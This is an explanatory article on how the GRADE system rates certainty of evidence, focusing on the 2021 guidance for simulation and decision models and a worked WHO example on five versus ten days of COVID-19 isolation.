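# Rating the certainty of evidence from simulation and decision models in GRADE

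## What GRADE rates and why models need a rating

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating how far people who make health decisions can trust the evidence. Its working group formed in 2000, when health organisations were using many incompatible scales to grade evidence. According to *GRADE Guidelines 30* (Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues), more than 110 organisations now use the system, for questions ranging from patient treatment to insurance coverage and environmental hazards. The World Health Organization (WHO) is one of them. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* (Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis, 2023) also lists Cochrane, the largest producer of evidence reviews in medicine, and the United Kingdom's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence among the bodies that endorse it.

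GRADE rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), part of *Core GRADE*, a seven-article series on the essentials of the system published in the BMJ in 2025, gives the wording for each level. At high certainty a reviewer may write that a treatment improves an outcome, at moderate certainty that it likely does, and at low certainty that it may. At very low certainty the reviewer can say only that they are very uncertain.

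A rating's starting level depends on the type of study. Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, start at high. Non-randomised studies, which compare people who happened to receive a treatment with people who did not, start at low because the two groups may have differed beforehand in ways that statistical adjustment cannot remove. Raters then move the level down or up.

GRADE users rate certainty for one outcome at a time, looking at the whole body of evidence on that outcome. The same trials can earn different ratings for different outcomes. When many patients stop attending the clinic, researchers can still find out who has died but not how the others feel, so a trial may be sound on survival and weak on quality of life. A panel that needs one overall rating usually takes the lowest among the outcomes critical to its decision, as BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*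 explains.

### Reasons to move the rating

There are five reasons for rating down. Risk of bias means that flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies could push the result systematically in one direction. In a review of 15 trials of programmes to get young children to eat more vegetables, ten trials with such flaws carried 69% of the statistical weight, and the reviewers lowered the rating. Indirectness is a mismatch between the studies and the question, for example when the trials enrolled middle-aged adults but the decision concerns nursing home residents. Inconsistency is unexplained disagreement between studies, as when one trial finds that a drug halves heart attacks, an equally careful one finds no effect, and no difference in dose or patients explains the gap.

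Imprecision is uncertainty due to chance. Statisticians express it with a 95% confidence interval, the range within which the true effect plausibly lies if chance is the only source of error. In a review of patients with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, a reduced dose of steroids was associated with 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Because that range includes both an important benefit and an important harm, Guyatt and colleagues advise lowering the certainty rating by two levels.

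Publication bias arises when published studies differ from unpublished ones. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they had been positive.

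Evidence from non-randomised studies can be rated up for three reasons. The first is a large effect. Infants who slept on their fronts had about four and a half times the odds of sudden infant death of those who slept on their backs, which warrants a rise of one level. The second is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment brings more of the effect. In one analysis of radiotherapy after prostate surgery, each additional gray of radiation went with a 2% increase in relapse-free survival. Gradients can mislead, though. Several studies found that pancreatic cancer rose with coffee consumption, but the cause was smoking, and heavy smokers drank more coffee. The third reason applies when any leftover difference between the groups would have hidden the effect, for example when the sicker patients received the drug and still did better. Brozek and colleagues keep this reason in their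 list of eight domains, while *Core GRADE* drops it.

Raters may raise the certainty of evidence by one level for a large effect, where the relative risk (the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other) is above 2 or below 0.5, and by two levels when it is above 5 or below 0.2. These cut-offs are themselves based on modelling studies, in which hidden differences between groups were seldom strong enough to produce effects of that size.

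*Developing WHO guidelines* (Egger, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes certainty of evidence and strength of recommendation as the two separate considerations in GRADE. A panel decides the strength by weighing benefits against harms, along with factors such as cost and what patients value. Certainty also affects the strength. According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, and low certainty leads to a conditional recommendation except in special circumstances.

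### The target of the rating

For years GRADE defined certainty as confidence that an estimate of effect is correct. This left unclear what raters were supposed to be certain of, and suggested that "high certainty" applied to the number itself. *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017) replaced that reading with one that became official guidance. Raters now state how certain they are of a specific claim, called the target, which is that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a chosen range.

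Their example is a hypothetical treatment that prevents major strokes. The pooled trials show an absolute reduction of 1.3 percentage points, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.0. If the treatment is cheap and nearly harmless, a panel might recommend it for a reduction as small as 0.5 points. The whole interval is above that threshold, so certainty is high if the other four domains raise no concern. If the treatment also causes heart attacks in an extra 0.5% of patients, the panel might require a stroke reduction of at least 1 point. The best estimate is still above the threshold, but the lower end of the interval is not, so certainty falls to moderate even though the trial results are the same. For a patient who would accept treatment for any reduction above 2 points, it doesn't matter whether the true reduction is 2.1 or 3. One can therefore be highly confident that an effect is big enough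 to act on while having little idea of its exact size.

*Core GRADE* reduces the choice to two thresholds, the null (no effect) and the minimal important difference, which is the smallest change that patients would consider important. The choice can change the rating. In pooled trials of patients with pneumonia, steroids were associated with 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The interval excludes the null, so reviewers using that threshold have no reason to rate down for imprecision. Reviewers using the minimal important difference would rate down if they set it at 10 deaths per 1,000, which falls within the interval, but not if they set it at 5, which falls outside.

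The target of the rating changes again when the best estimate is close to zero. In *Rating certainty when the target threshold is the null*, Zeng, Hultcrantz and colleagues discuss a review in which steroids for sepsis were associated with 3 more stomach or bowel bleeds per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 5 fewer to 13 more. Rating certainty that steroids increase bleeding would be misleading, so reviewers should instead rate their certainty that steroids make little or no difference. If they judge that even 13 more bleeds per 1,000 would be too few to matter, they have no reason to lower that certainty for imprecision.

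A GRADE rating always depends on a threshold as well as on the evidence. Hultcrantz and colleagues give the case of ticagrelor, a drug that prevents clots after a heart attack and may save one life a year among a hundred patients. A rich country might adopt it for a smaller benefit than that, and so be highly certain that the benefit is sufficient. A poor country, where the same money could save far more people in other ways, might require a reduction in deaths ten times as large, and could be highly certain that the drug falls short. Both would be using the system correctly. A reader therefore learns little from a rating copied out of its report without its threshold, so Hultcrantz and colleagues ask authors to state the threshold. *GRADE Certainty Ratings*, a 2025 update by Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, kept GRADE's definition of certainty and dropped only a set of labels for how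 much context a threshold reflects, which had confused users.

According to the 2017 paper, a confidence interval accounts only for chance, which also matters for calculated numbers. If the studies are biased or indirect, the range of believable effects is wider than the interval or shifted to one side of it, and no formula gives that range exactly. The published interval can lie well clear of a threshold while the believable range does not, so a rater has to judge the other domains even when the interval looks reassuring.

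### What counts as a model

In GRADE, a model is a set of equations or rules that turns inputs into an estimate of something nobody has directly observed. Brozek and colleagues begin with the simplest case, a single multiplication. Suppose trials show that a treatment cuts the risk of death by a fifth, and 10% of untreated patients in a certain hospital die. The treatment should then save 2 patients in every 100 there. This figure is calculated by multiplying a relative effect from the trials by a baseline risk from another source, so it has the weaknesses of both.

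*Core GRADE* tells reviewers to calculate absolute effects this way, so ordinary GRADE reports already contain small models. The baseline risk can matter as much as the trials. Halving a risk of 2% spares 1 patient in 100, while halving a risk of 40% spares 20 in 100.

The most complex models have dozens of equations and need considerable computing power. A transmission model of an infectious disease typically divides a population into groups such as the susceptible, the infected and the immune, and calculates step by step how many people move from one to the next. Because each infection can lead to others, a vaccine in such a model also protects people who never received it. A microsimulation generates a large number of imaginary individuals, each of whom ages and may develop a tumour according to set probabilities, and runs the same population with and without an intervention such as a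 screening programme. The difference in deaths between the two runs is the estimated benefit of screening.

Brozek and colleagues classify models as mechanistic, empirical or hybrid. Mechanistic models represent causal steps, such as contact and infection in a transmission model. Empirical models predict an outcome from input data without representing the causal steps, and hybrid models combine the two.

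They leave out statistical models that estimate associations between measured variables, such as meta-analysis, which pools results from several studies. The exclusion makes sense because a meta-analysis summarises effects that researchers observed in patients, and the usual GRADE domains were built to rate that kind of evidence. Egger and colleagues similarly distinguish statistical modelling, which describes variation and association in observed individual data, from mathematical modelling, which addresses more complex situations and relies more heavily on assumptions about structure. If those assumptions are wrong, the output can be wrong however good the data. The distinction is less clear in practice, because the results of statistical analyses often become inputs to mathematical models. The pooled relative effect in the hospital example above comes from a meta-analysis, and it becomes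 part of a model as soon as someone multiplies it by a local baseline risk.

### When health bodies turn to models

Daniel Bernoulli modelled smallpox in 1760, and Ronald Ross modelled malaria in 1908. Health bodies now use models mostly where a trial would be too slow, too narrow, unethical or impossible. Egger and colleagues collected the typical situations from a survey of experts, published examples and a 2016 WHO workshop in Geneva. Trials end after months or a few years, so models extend their results, for example to estimate ten years of outcomes from the dementia drug donepezil. Patients in ordinary care skip more doses than trial participants do, and a model can estimate how that affects the benefit of blood pressure tablets. Trials that follow individuals may miss a programme's indirect effects on a whole population, such as those of vaccinating boys against the human papillomavirus,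 which causes cervical cancer. Models can also estimate the size of a problem, such as the number of people worldwide who carry latent tuberculosis. They can also help early in an outbreak, when there may be no studies of the available measures.

Egger and colleagues reviewed the 185 guidelines that WHO's review committee approved from 2007 to 2015 and found that 42 (23%) referred to mathematical modelling studies. The guideline panels rarely assessed those studies formally as part of the evidence and often had no quality criteria for them, whereas they would have assessed a trial in the same guideline on each of GRADE's five domains.

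Of 151 experts surveyed from 28 countries, 95% thought that modelling should inform guidance on public health measures, and 60% thought that its findings can sometimes provide the same level of evidence as empirical research. About half of the respondents were modellers, and respondents were recruited through a chain of invitations, so these figures reflect the views of an interested group more than a settled view in medicine. Respondents also warned against using models to cover up a lack of empirical research. Egger and colleagues would not base a recommendation on a model that makes implausible assumptions, lacks adequate validation, or produces predictions that vary widely across plausible inputs.

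Those warnings are hard to turn into a rating because GRADE's starting levels depend on whether researchers randomised their patients, and a simulation has no patients. Egger and colleagues found four comprehensive frameworks for judging models, each with between 38 and 66 questions. But Brozek and colleagues objected that the existing guidance confused careful work with complete reporting, and that it did not clearly separate doubt about the inputs from doubt about the model itself. The GRADE working group's 2021 guidance on modelled evidence starts from that separation.

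## How the 2021 guidance rates a model's output

The guidance grew out of a workshop in Hamilton, Ontario, on 15 and 16 May 2017. The organisers invited people who build or use models in fields that rarely work together, including infectious disease, cost-effectiveness, diagnosis, toxicology, environmental chemistry and health ethics. Participants worked from a draft framework and a list of competing terms. Brozek and colleagues published the result online in September 2020 and in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in January 2021. They describe it as a general outline and leave the details to later articles.

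Modellers in different disciplines used "directness", "applicability", "generalisability", "relevance" or "external validity" for much the same idea, which is how well the available data apply to the situation of interest. The workshop kept GRADE's term, "directness". It recommended "credibility" instead of "quality" for the soundness of the model itself, and it distinguished credibility from the quality of reporting, since a poorly described model may still be a good one.

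Participants agreed that all of GRADE's domains, the five that lower certainty and the three that raise it, apply to models. The material a rater examines under each domain is different for models.

### Describing the model one would want

Raters first describe the ideal target model, the one that would best represent the decision problem, including its population, interventions or exposures, outcomes, and the relationships between them. They can use this description as a plan for building a model or as a standard for judging an existing one. Brozek and colleagues also think it helps prevent the available data from determining a model's structure and inputs. For example, a team with excellent hospital records but no household data could easily model how a disease spreads within hospitals when the decision concerns schools.

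Raters then have three options. They can build a new model for the question. The workshop thought this would almost always be best in an ideal situation, but it takes skill, money, time and enough knowledge of the subject to tell whether a new model would improve on the old ones. They can also find an existing model of the same or a similar problem and use it as it stands or adapt it, which many researchers try first. Adapting a model requires suitable input data and access to the original, which is often proprietary, no longer maintained, or too opaque for anyone else to alter.

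The remaining option is to use the results of several existing models. This makes sense when nobody knows enough about the subject to say which model is most relevant, or when several are relevant but use different inputs. Choosing only the model that seems best can then lead to a wrong estimate and a wrong decision.

Researchers who want to reuse a model have to search for candidates systematically, with eligibility criteria drawn from the ideal target model. Brozek and colleagues distinguish two kinds of search by purpose. In a systematic review, researchers intend from the start to combine the results they find. In a systematic survey, they look at how others have modelled the question, hoping to find the one model closest to the ideal, and use several only if no single model will do. If nothing they find is sufficiently direct and free of bias, they should ideally build their own.

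Whichever option they take, raters assess each output separately. A screening simulation might use well-measured test accuracy to calculate false alarms but rough estimates of how fast tumours grow to calculate deaths prevented, so the two outputs should not get the same rating.

### How a weak input limits the output

A model's output is biased when it is systematically too high or too low. Brozek and colleagues say the risk of bias depends on the credibility of the model and the certainty of the evidence behind its inputs.

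Raters assess each model input as a body of evidence, using the existing GRADE guidance for that type of evidence, whether it is a treatment effect, a baseline risk or a measure of what patients value. Ideally, an input summarises all the relevant studies that meet criteria fixed in advance. Brozek and colleagues warn against using whatever evidence is available, or the first study found in a database. A single source, such as a national survey of how common a disease is in the exact population of interest, can be enough for a narrow question.

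The ratings of the separate inputs are then combined under the lowest-input rule, which says that certainty across a model's inputs cannot exceed the lowest rating of any input to which the output proved sensitive. Brozek and colleagues derive this from GRADE's older principle that overall certainty cannot be higher than that of the least certain evidence critical to a decision. The sensitivity condition corresponds to "critical" in the older principle, so poorly supported inputs that barely change the output do not lower the rating, even if there are dozens of them.

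To apply the rule, raters first list the inputs they expect to matter when they describe the ideal target model. Once the model runs, they check that list with a sensitivity analysis, changing inputs or assumptions to see how much the output moves. They also have to decide how much movement counts. Brozek and colleagues set no cut-off, but in their example of an economic model, the analyst compares the cost-effectiveness ratio with the price a health system is willing to pay. This ties sensitivity to a decision threshold, as GRADE does with its ratings.

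In the hospital calculation from the previous section, a treatment that cuts deaths by a fifth saves 2 patients in every 100. Suppose the trial evidence is high certainty, but the 10% death rate without treatment comes from patchy, low-certainty records and could really be anywhere from 6% to 14%. The treatment would then save between 1.2 and 2.8 patients per 100. A panel that requires at least 1 life saved per 100 would adopt the treatment across the whole range, so for that panel the output is not sensitive to the death rate and the patchy records do not limit the rating. If a panel requires at least 1.5, its decision depends on where in the range the death rate falls, so certainty across the inputs can be no higher than low.

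The rating therefore depends heavily on the range over which modellers vary each input. The true value of a weakly supported input may well lie outside its published confidence interval. If modellers vary the input only within that interval, they may wrongly conclude that the output is insensitive to it and so not let it limit the rating.

The method of sensitivity analysis also matters. Modellers can vary one input at a time, or they can use global sensitivity analysis, which varies many inputs together and measures how much each contributes. In the hospital example, the threshold is 1 life saved per 100. The treatment still saves 1.2 lives if the death rate is 6%, or if the death rate stays at 10% but the treatment cuts deaths by only 12%. With both changes together, it saves only 0.72. A modeller who tested the inputs one at a time would have concluded that the output was insensitive to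 either.

The rule sets only an upper limit, and certainty will probably often be lower. A panel weighs its critical outcomes side by side, but a model multiplies its inputs or feeds one into the next, so errors can build up. If a conclusion holds only when three inputs are all roughly right, and each has an independent 80% chance of being so, the chance that all three are roughly right is about 51%. Errors can also cancel out, and varying all the inputs together helps show which is happening. But the rule gives the same limit to a model with one influential input of moderate certainty as to a model with nine such inputs.

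### What makes a model credible

A model can be wrong even if its inputs are perfect. Brozek and colleagues define credibility as the features of a model's design or execution that affect the risk of over- or underestimating the true effect. They name conceptualisation, structure, calibration and validation as the main influences on credibility, with details that will differ between disciplines.

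Conceptualisation is the modellers' account of the problem and the processes that matter to it. Egger and colleagues cite interviews with 12 modellers from universities and companies, who agreed that understanding the disease or clinical situation comes first and stressed that clinicians need to take part in model development.

A model's structure is its parts and how they connect. The HIV Modelling Consortium compared several models of what would happen if many more people with HIV received antiretroviral drugs, which make them less infectious. According to Egger and colleagues, models predicted a smaller long-term effect on new infections if they allowed sexual behaviour to vary between people, divided the population by age, or included drug resistance. These are all choices about structure, and better data on a model's other inputs will not make up for leaving out drug resistance.

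Calibration means adjusting uncertain inputs until the model reproduces observed data. *Calibration of transmission-dynamic infectious disease models* (2025) covers 419 models of tuberculosis, HIV and malaria. For 40% of them, the main reason for calibrating was that the input values were unknown or ambiguous. However, different combinations of values can match the same data. For example, 1,000 reported cases could mean 2,000 infections with half reported or 10,000 with a tenth reported, which would imply very different levels of immunity in the population. Readers need to know how the modellers calibrated a model to judge the calibration. The review found every item on its reporting list for only 18 of the 419 models, and computer code for only 82.

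Calibration also makes it harder to separate a model from its inputs. A calibrated value is estimated by fitting the model to observed data rather than measured in a study, so a fault in the model's structure passes into the input. Brozek and colleagues place calibration under credibility but give no rule for rating a calibrated value as an input.

Validation means checking a finished model. *Guidelines on reporting and assessing dynamic mathematical models of infectious diseases* (Chaturvedi, Bartz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five types. To assess face validity, people judge whether the model's structure is plausible and whether surprising results have an explanation. Internal validity is whether the equations and code do what the modellers intended. Cross-model validity is agreement with similar models. External validity is agreement between the model's outputs and observations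 that the modellers did not use to build it. Predictive validity is success in forecasting later events.

The external and predictive checks are the most informative, because only they compare the output with what actually happened. Models that share a mistaken assumption will agree with one another, and a mistaken model can look plausible to experts who make the same mistake. But external and predictive checks are also the hardest to carry out where models are most useful, because modellers often estimate things that nobody can observe, or that nobody will observe for decades. Chaturvedi and colleagues accept that predictive validity may be impossible to establish in some situations that call for a model.

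Modellers also skip checks they could do. *Is there a place for sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening?*, a review of cost-effectiveness models, reports that most had sufficient external validity, but almost none had any record of someone verifying the equations and searching the code for errors. The reviewers found that validation was the models' most critical weakness, and they excluded one model from their synthesis because it had severe weaknesses in almost every respect.

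### Tools for judging credibility

Raters who want a checklist can use the ISPOR-AMCP-NPC questionnaire, published in *Questionnaire to Assess Relevance and Credibility of Modeling Studies* (Caro, Eddy, Kan and colleagues, 2014). It is named after the three US-based organisations it was prepared for, which are ISPOR (a society for health economics and outcomes research), the Academy of Managed Care Pharmacy and the National Pharmaceutical Council. Caro and colleagues wrote it for people deciding whether to pay for a new health technology. Many of them had come to distrust models because of their assumptions, technical complexity and funding from interested parties.

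The questionnaire has two parts. The relevance part covers the population, interventions, outcomes and context, which is close to what GRADE means by directness. The credibility part covers validation, design, data, analysis, reporting, interpretation and conflicts of interest. Helper questions break down each main question. Certain answers trigger a "fatal flaw" warning, which means that nobody should base a decision on the model. The questions refer to the user's own decision, so the same model could pass for one decision and fail for another. For example, the user judges whether the model's internal verification is "sufficient to make its results credible for your decision".

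Chaturvedi and colleagues found 53 articles with guidance on reporting or assessing models, 33 of them from health economics, and sorted the recommendations into 31 topics under seven broad headings. Nearly all the tools cover parameter values and their uncertainty. Of the 24 quality assessment tools, 15 cover external validation and only 9 cover whether modellers interpret their results fairly. Few articles mention the choice of software. Only 11 of the 53 articles are about infectious disease models, and each has a narrow scope, such as drug-resistant infections in hospitals or epidemic forecasting.

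The ISPOR-AMCP-NPC questionnaire is one of only six assessment tools with something under all seven headings, yet it has no question on calibration. It is included under "parameterisation and calibration" because it has questions about parameter values. A model can therefore do well on one of the most complete tools available even if nobody has examined how the modellers arrived at the inputs they could not measure. Chaturvedi and colleagues sorted the recommendations by their own judgement and stress that a topic's frequency does not indicate its importance, but the lack of a calibration question does not depend on how they counted.

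The tools have had little effect on practice in this field. In a random sample of 100 recent infectious disease modelling studies, Chaturvedi and colleagues found one that reported following any guideline. CADTH, Canada's agency for assessing drugs and other health technologies, developed its own validation tool because existing checklists focused more on thorough reporting than on whether a model was technically valid. Brozek and colleagues also complained of this confusion between reporting and soundness.

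Raters using the same checklist can also disagree. In *Reporting health care decision models* (2015), six raters applied an older checklist to nine modelling studies from three medical specialties. Their intra-class correlation, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.69. The differences between raters were not statistically significant, but a sample of nine studies could easily miss a real difference. Egger and colleagues doubt that any one checklist can suit every set of models, and they advise against leaving the assessment of credibility to modellers alone, especially those who built the model.

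In the 2021 guidance, Brozek and colleagues differ most from Egger and colleagues in rating input data separately from a model's credibility. Egger and colleagues count input data, including their risk of bias, as part of credibility, along with the model's structure, transparency and validation. The separation matters for the lowest-input rule, which works only if every influential input has its own rating. In a single judgement of credibility, careful programming could make up for a poorly supported infection rate without making the rate more accurate. The remedies also differ, since more research can improve a weak input but a weak structure has to be redesigned.

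Reviewers who combine the two approaches can penalise the same flaw twice. In *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening*, a review prepared for a European Commission initiative, reviewers started each modelled outcome at the lowest certainty among the model's main inputs. They then used the questionnaire's credibility items to judge risk of bias and its relevance items to judge indirectness. Because the credibility items include questions about data, a poor input can lower the starting level and then lower the rating again for risk of bias, unless reviewers set those questions aside.

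### Directness and the remaining domains

To judge directness, raters compare the model's population, interventions, comparators, time span, perspective and outcomes with those of the ideal target model. Brozek and colleagues give the example of birth defects in children whose mothers had long-term exposure to a chemical. A model of this risk is indirect if it assumes short-term exposure, a different route into the body, or a similar substance instead of the actual one.

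Under the 2021 guidance, raters look for two kinds of indirectness. The model's inputs may differ from those the ideal target model would have, and its output may not directly address the decision. For example, a model might predict the birth defects in question for the right group of mothers, which makes its output direct, but rely on data from a related chemical, which makes its inputs indirect. Existing models often have indirect inputs because their developers may have chosen them for a different decision.

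Indirectness is also a reason to rate down individual inputs, so raters have to take care not to count the same mismatch twice. They would do so if they lowered an input's rating because its data came from a related chemical, and then lowered the output's rating for the same reason.

Inconsistency in a single model comes from its inputs. Economic models use utilities, numbers that rate quality of life in a given state of health, with 1 meaning full health. Suppose two credible studies estimate the utility of life with a certain condition, one at 0.6 and the other at 0.8, for no known reason. A treatment that gives patients ten more years with the condition is then worth either 6 or 8 years of full health. Sensitivity analysis shows whether this difference affects the decision. If the treatment is cost-effective at both values, it doesn't.

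To judge imprecision, raters need the spread of the output as well as the best estimate. Modellers usually obtain it with a probabilistic sensitivity analysis, running the model many times with inputs drawn at random each time from their plausible ranges. Brozek and colleagues consider it essential for every modelling report to include information on this variability. Like a confidence interval, the spread can be too narrow, because it reflects only the ranges the modellers put in and usually a single model structure. In environmental health, where inputs are often qualitative, raters may instead judge whether the data behind an output are rich and plentiful enough.

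Publication bias is hardly a concern when raters build their own model. It becomes a concern when they reuse a model and know, or strongly suspect, that others have built similar models that are not available. If there is no good explanation for why those models are missing, their outputs might differ systematically from those of the available model, and raters may have less confidence in it.

The guidance is tentative about rating up. Workshop participants thought that a dose-response gradient could raise certainty in some disciplines, such as environmental health, and that the value of a large effect would depend on the discipline. The remaining reason for rating up would apply to a conservative model, which leaves out something in the intervention's favour and still finds a benefit, but participants were still discussing whether a real example existed. There is reason to be more cautious.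 Researchers observe a gradient in a study of patients, but a model may show one only because the modellers wrote an equation in which more exposure causes more harm, and such a gradient adds nothing to the evidence for the equation. A large modelled effect can likewise result from an assumption.

### When there are several models

Raters who use several models first assess risk of bias and directness in each, then make a judgement across all of them. Systematic reviews of models are harder than reviews of trials because the methods are less established, fewer people have the skills, and the results vary more. Some models will be too indirect to be useful. Brozek and colleagues want raters to set the criteria for excluding them before the search begins, so that nobody can drop a model because of its results.

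They also warn against double counting. Researchers often use the same model, with the same structure and assumptions, in several studies with different inputs. If reviewers treated five such studies as five models, agreement between them would look like independent confirmation when it mostly reflected one shared design. They suggest keeping only the version with the most direct inputs for the question. This does not address the case where models with different structures take a key input from the same study and so share any error in it.

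Models of the same question always differ somewhat in their outputs, and raters have to decide whether the differences would lead to different conclusions. If they would, but the models' structure or inputs explain them, raters can present the results separately for each relevant subgroup. If nobody can explain them, certainty may be lower. Ideally the modelling groups would meet to work out where the differences come from, as the HIV Modelling Consortium did. Its models varied greatly in structure and complexity, but all of them suggested that antiretroviral treatment could substantially reduce new infections if enough people received it and kept taking it. They broadly agreed on the short-term effect but diverged more on the long-term effect and on how efficiently treatment prevents infections. A rater could reasonably be more certain that treatment reduces infections than of the size of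 the reduction after several decades.

A set of models also needs a statement of imprecision. When researchers combine outputs numerically, they report the range of estimates and its variability. When they only summarise the models in words, Brozek and colleagues still want some indication of how widely the results vary.

### What the guidance leaves open

Brozek and colleagues explain how to rate the inputs and what to consider in judging the model's credibility, but they do not explain how to combine the two into one level of certainty, which is the main gap in the guidance. Suppose that all the influential inputs are of moderate certainty and nobody has compared the model with independent data. Two raters could follow the published text and reach different ratings. One might start from the inputs and lower the rating by one level for the missing validation, which gives low certainty. The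 other might judge the model's credibility to be moderate as well and take the lower of the two judgements, which leaves the rating at moderate.

Brozek and colleagues say that this and other matters are unfinished. They promised further articles on choosing the best of several models, using several together, assessing the credibility of different types of model, and combining credibility with the certainty of the inputs. They also planned worked examples, training materials and a validation of the approach.

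The working group does not appear to have published this guidance by late 2026, although its numbered series has continued. Number 40 is a framework for making decisions in environmental and occupational health, and *Summarizing an approach for tailoring the GRADE EtD framework for new contexts* (Senerth, Whaley and colleagues, 2026) is a commentary on it. Number 41 is the clarification of thresholds by Hultcrantz and colleagues. In February 2026, Cuello-Garcia, Morgan and colleagues, including Brozek, published guidance on when to use randomised and non-randomised studies together. None of these papers provides the missing step for models.

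*Certainty of the Global Burden of Disease 2019 Modelled Prevalence Estimates* applied the 2021 guidance to estimates of how common low back pain, neck pain and knee osteoarthritis are. The reviewers assessed the credibility of each disease model and the certainty of its inputs, as Brozek and colleagues recommend, but noted that no specific guidance existed for modelled prevalence.

*Economic evaluation of physical activity mass media campaigns across the globe*, a review of evidence for WHO, used its own scheme. It rated each model as poor, fair or good on quality of reporting, certainty of inputs, credibility, certainty of outputs and directness, then converted the results into one of GRADE's four levels. This produces a single rating, but it brings reporting quality back into the rating and treats the certainty of outputs as one of five components, whereas Brozek and colleagues treat it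 as the final result.

The joint guidance of several British infection societies, *Presymptomatic, asymptomatic and post-symptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, gives no overall GRADE rating for modelling studies because, according to its panel, no validated method exists. The panel did lower all the modelled evidence by at least one level for indirectness, because models estimate transmission less directly than studies of actual contacts do. It thus marked evidence down for coming from a model, whereas Brozek and colleagues would have compared each model with the ideal target model. Reviewers also have no agreed starting level, since Egger and colleagues propose starting modelling studies at low certainty, while the 2021 guidance sets only a limit based on the inputs.

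## Five or ten days of COVID-19 isolation: a model made of multiplications

By 2022 the dominant variant was Omicron, which spread more easily than earlier variants and generally caused milder illness. WHO still advised people who tested positive without symptoms to isolate for ten days. It advised people with symptoms to isolate for ten days from the first symptom, plus at least three more days without any. Isolation is a heavy economic, social and psychological burden, so WHO reviewed the advice. Its guideline panel wanted to know whether five days would be enough, and whether patients could leave isolation as soon as a rapid antigen test (a quick swab test for viral proteins) came back negative.

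Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in a WHO-funded rapid review and modelling study, found no randomised or observational studies that had compared these options and counted the resulting hospitalisations and deaths among other people. They found 15 cohort studies, with about 4,100 patients, that recorded how many people still tested positive between 5 and 14 days after diagnosis. To estimate hospital admissions from these test results, they built a model simple enough to check with a calculator.

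### The calculation

Gao and colleagues imagined 10,000 patients with confirmed COVID-19. Some of them still test positive when isolation ends. Each of those infects 0.96 other people on average, and 4.14% of the newly infected people go to hospital:

hospitalisations = 10,000 × share still positive × 0.96 × 0.0414

On day 5, 52.3% of patients still tested positive. For every 10,000 patients, a five-day rule releases 5,230 infectious people, who infect about 5,021 others, of whom 208 go to hospital. On day 10, 21.5% tested positive, so a ten-day rule releases 2,150 infectious people, leading to 2,064 new infections and 85 hospitalisations. The shorter isolation therefore leads to 123 more hospitalisations per 10,000 patients. To estimate deaths, Gao and colleagues replaced the hospitalisation rate with a case fatality rate (the share of confirmed cases who die) of 0.91%, which gives 46 deaths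 with five days of isolation and 19 with ten.

The model applies the same calculation separately to patients with and without symptoms, because the two groups differed sharply on day 5. All results are per 10,000 patients isolated, with the published 95% uncertainty intervals in brackets.

| Patients | Positive on day 5 | Hospitalisations, 5 days | Hospitalisations, 10 days | Extra hospitalisations | Extra deaths |
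|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.3% | 208 | 85 | 123 (74 to 182) | 27 (7 to 48) |
| Without symptoms | 27.1% | 108 | 85 | 23 (14 to 33) | 5 (1 to 9) |
| With symptoms | 68.1% | 271 | 85 | 186 (113 to 276) | 41 (11 to 73) |

### Why every factor matters

In a product, a given percentage change in any factor changes the result by the same percentage. If the hospitalisation rate falls by a tenth, from 4.14% to 3.73%, the 208 hospitalisations also fall by a tenth, to 187. Reducing the 0.96 or the share still positive by a tenth has the same effect. In a large simulation, by contrast, an input that feeds only a minor branch may hardly affect the result.

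The lowest-input rule caps certainty at the level of the least certain input that influences the output. In a model made of multiplications, every factor influences the output, so a modeller can never set a weak one aside for having little influence. A weak factor can be set aside only by testing against a decision threshold, as in the hospital example with patchy death records. Gao and colleagues gave no numerical threshold. They wrote that most people would consider the increase for patients with symptoms important, and that the increase for those without symptoms may be small enough to be unimportant. Without a threshold to test against, every factor is critical and the weakest one limits the rating.

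The difference between the two rules is even more sensitive to the positivity figures than the separate totals are. The extra hospitalisations are the gap between day-5 and day-10 positivity multiplied by the other two factors. For patients without symptoms, the gap is 27.1% minus 21.5%, or 5.6 percentage points. If the day-5 figure were a tenth lower, the gap would shrink to 2.9 points and the extra hospitalisations would fall by almost half. The evidence tables in WHO's *Clinical management of COVID-19* (2025) show that the 27.1% comes from two studies with a total of 71 patients, so a tenth of that figure is about two people.

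### From moderate inputs to a very low output

Gao and colleagues rated the antigen-test evidence as moderate certainty. They rated every hospitalisation and death estimate as very low, each time citing the moderate certainty of the parameters plus indirectness. Moderate-certainty inputs limit the estimates to moderate certainty, so they must have lowered the ratings two further levels. They do not say whether indirectness accounts for both levels. Elsewhere they attribute the very low rating to uncertainty about key parameters, in particular the reproduction number (the 0.96) and the hospitalisation rate, but they report no formal rating for either.

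There are good reasons to rate the evidence down substantially for indirectness. The panel cared about hospital admissions among contacts, but the studies measured antigen test results in patients. Although WHO writes for every country, all five studies behind the overall day-5 figure and all three behind the day-10 figure took place in the United States. The 0.96 is also a US estimate, from March 2022. The model compares five days of isolation with ten, but the existing rule for patients with symptoms was ten days plus three without symptoms.

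The starting rating of moderate is harder to defend. The day-10 figure of 21.5% has a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 64.1%. It comes from three studies with 368 patients. If all those patients had been in one study, chance alone would produce an interval of only about 17% to 26%, so most of the width must come from disagreement between the studies. Both the wide interval and the unexplained disagreement are grounds for rating the figure down. A rater who called this input low would reach the same final rating, very low, with a single deduction for indirectness, and readers could see where the rating came from.

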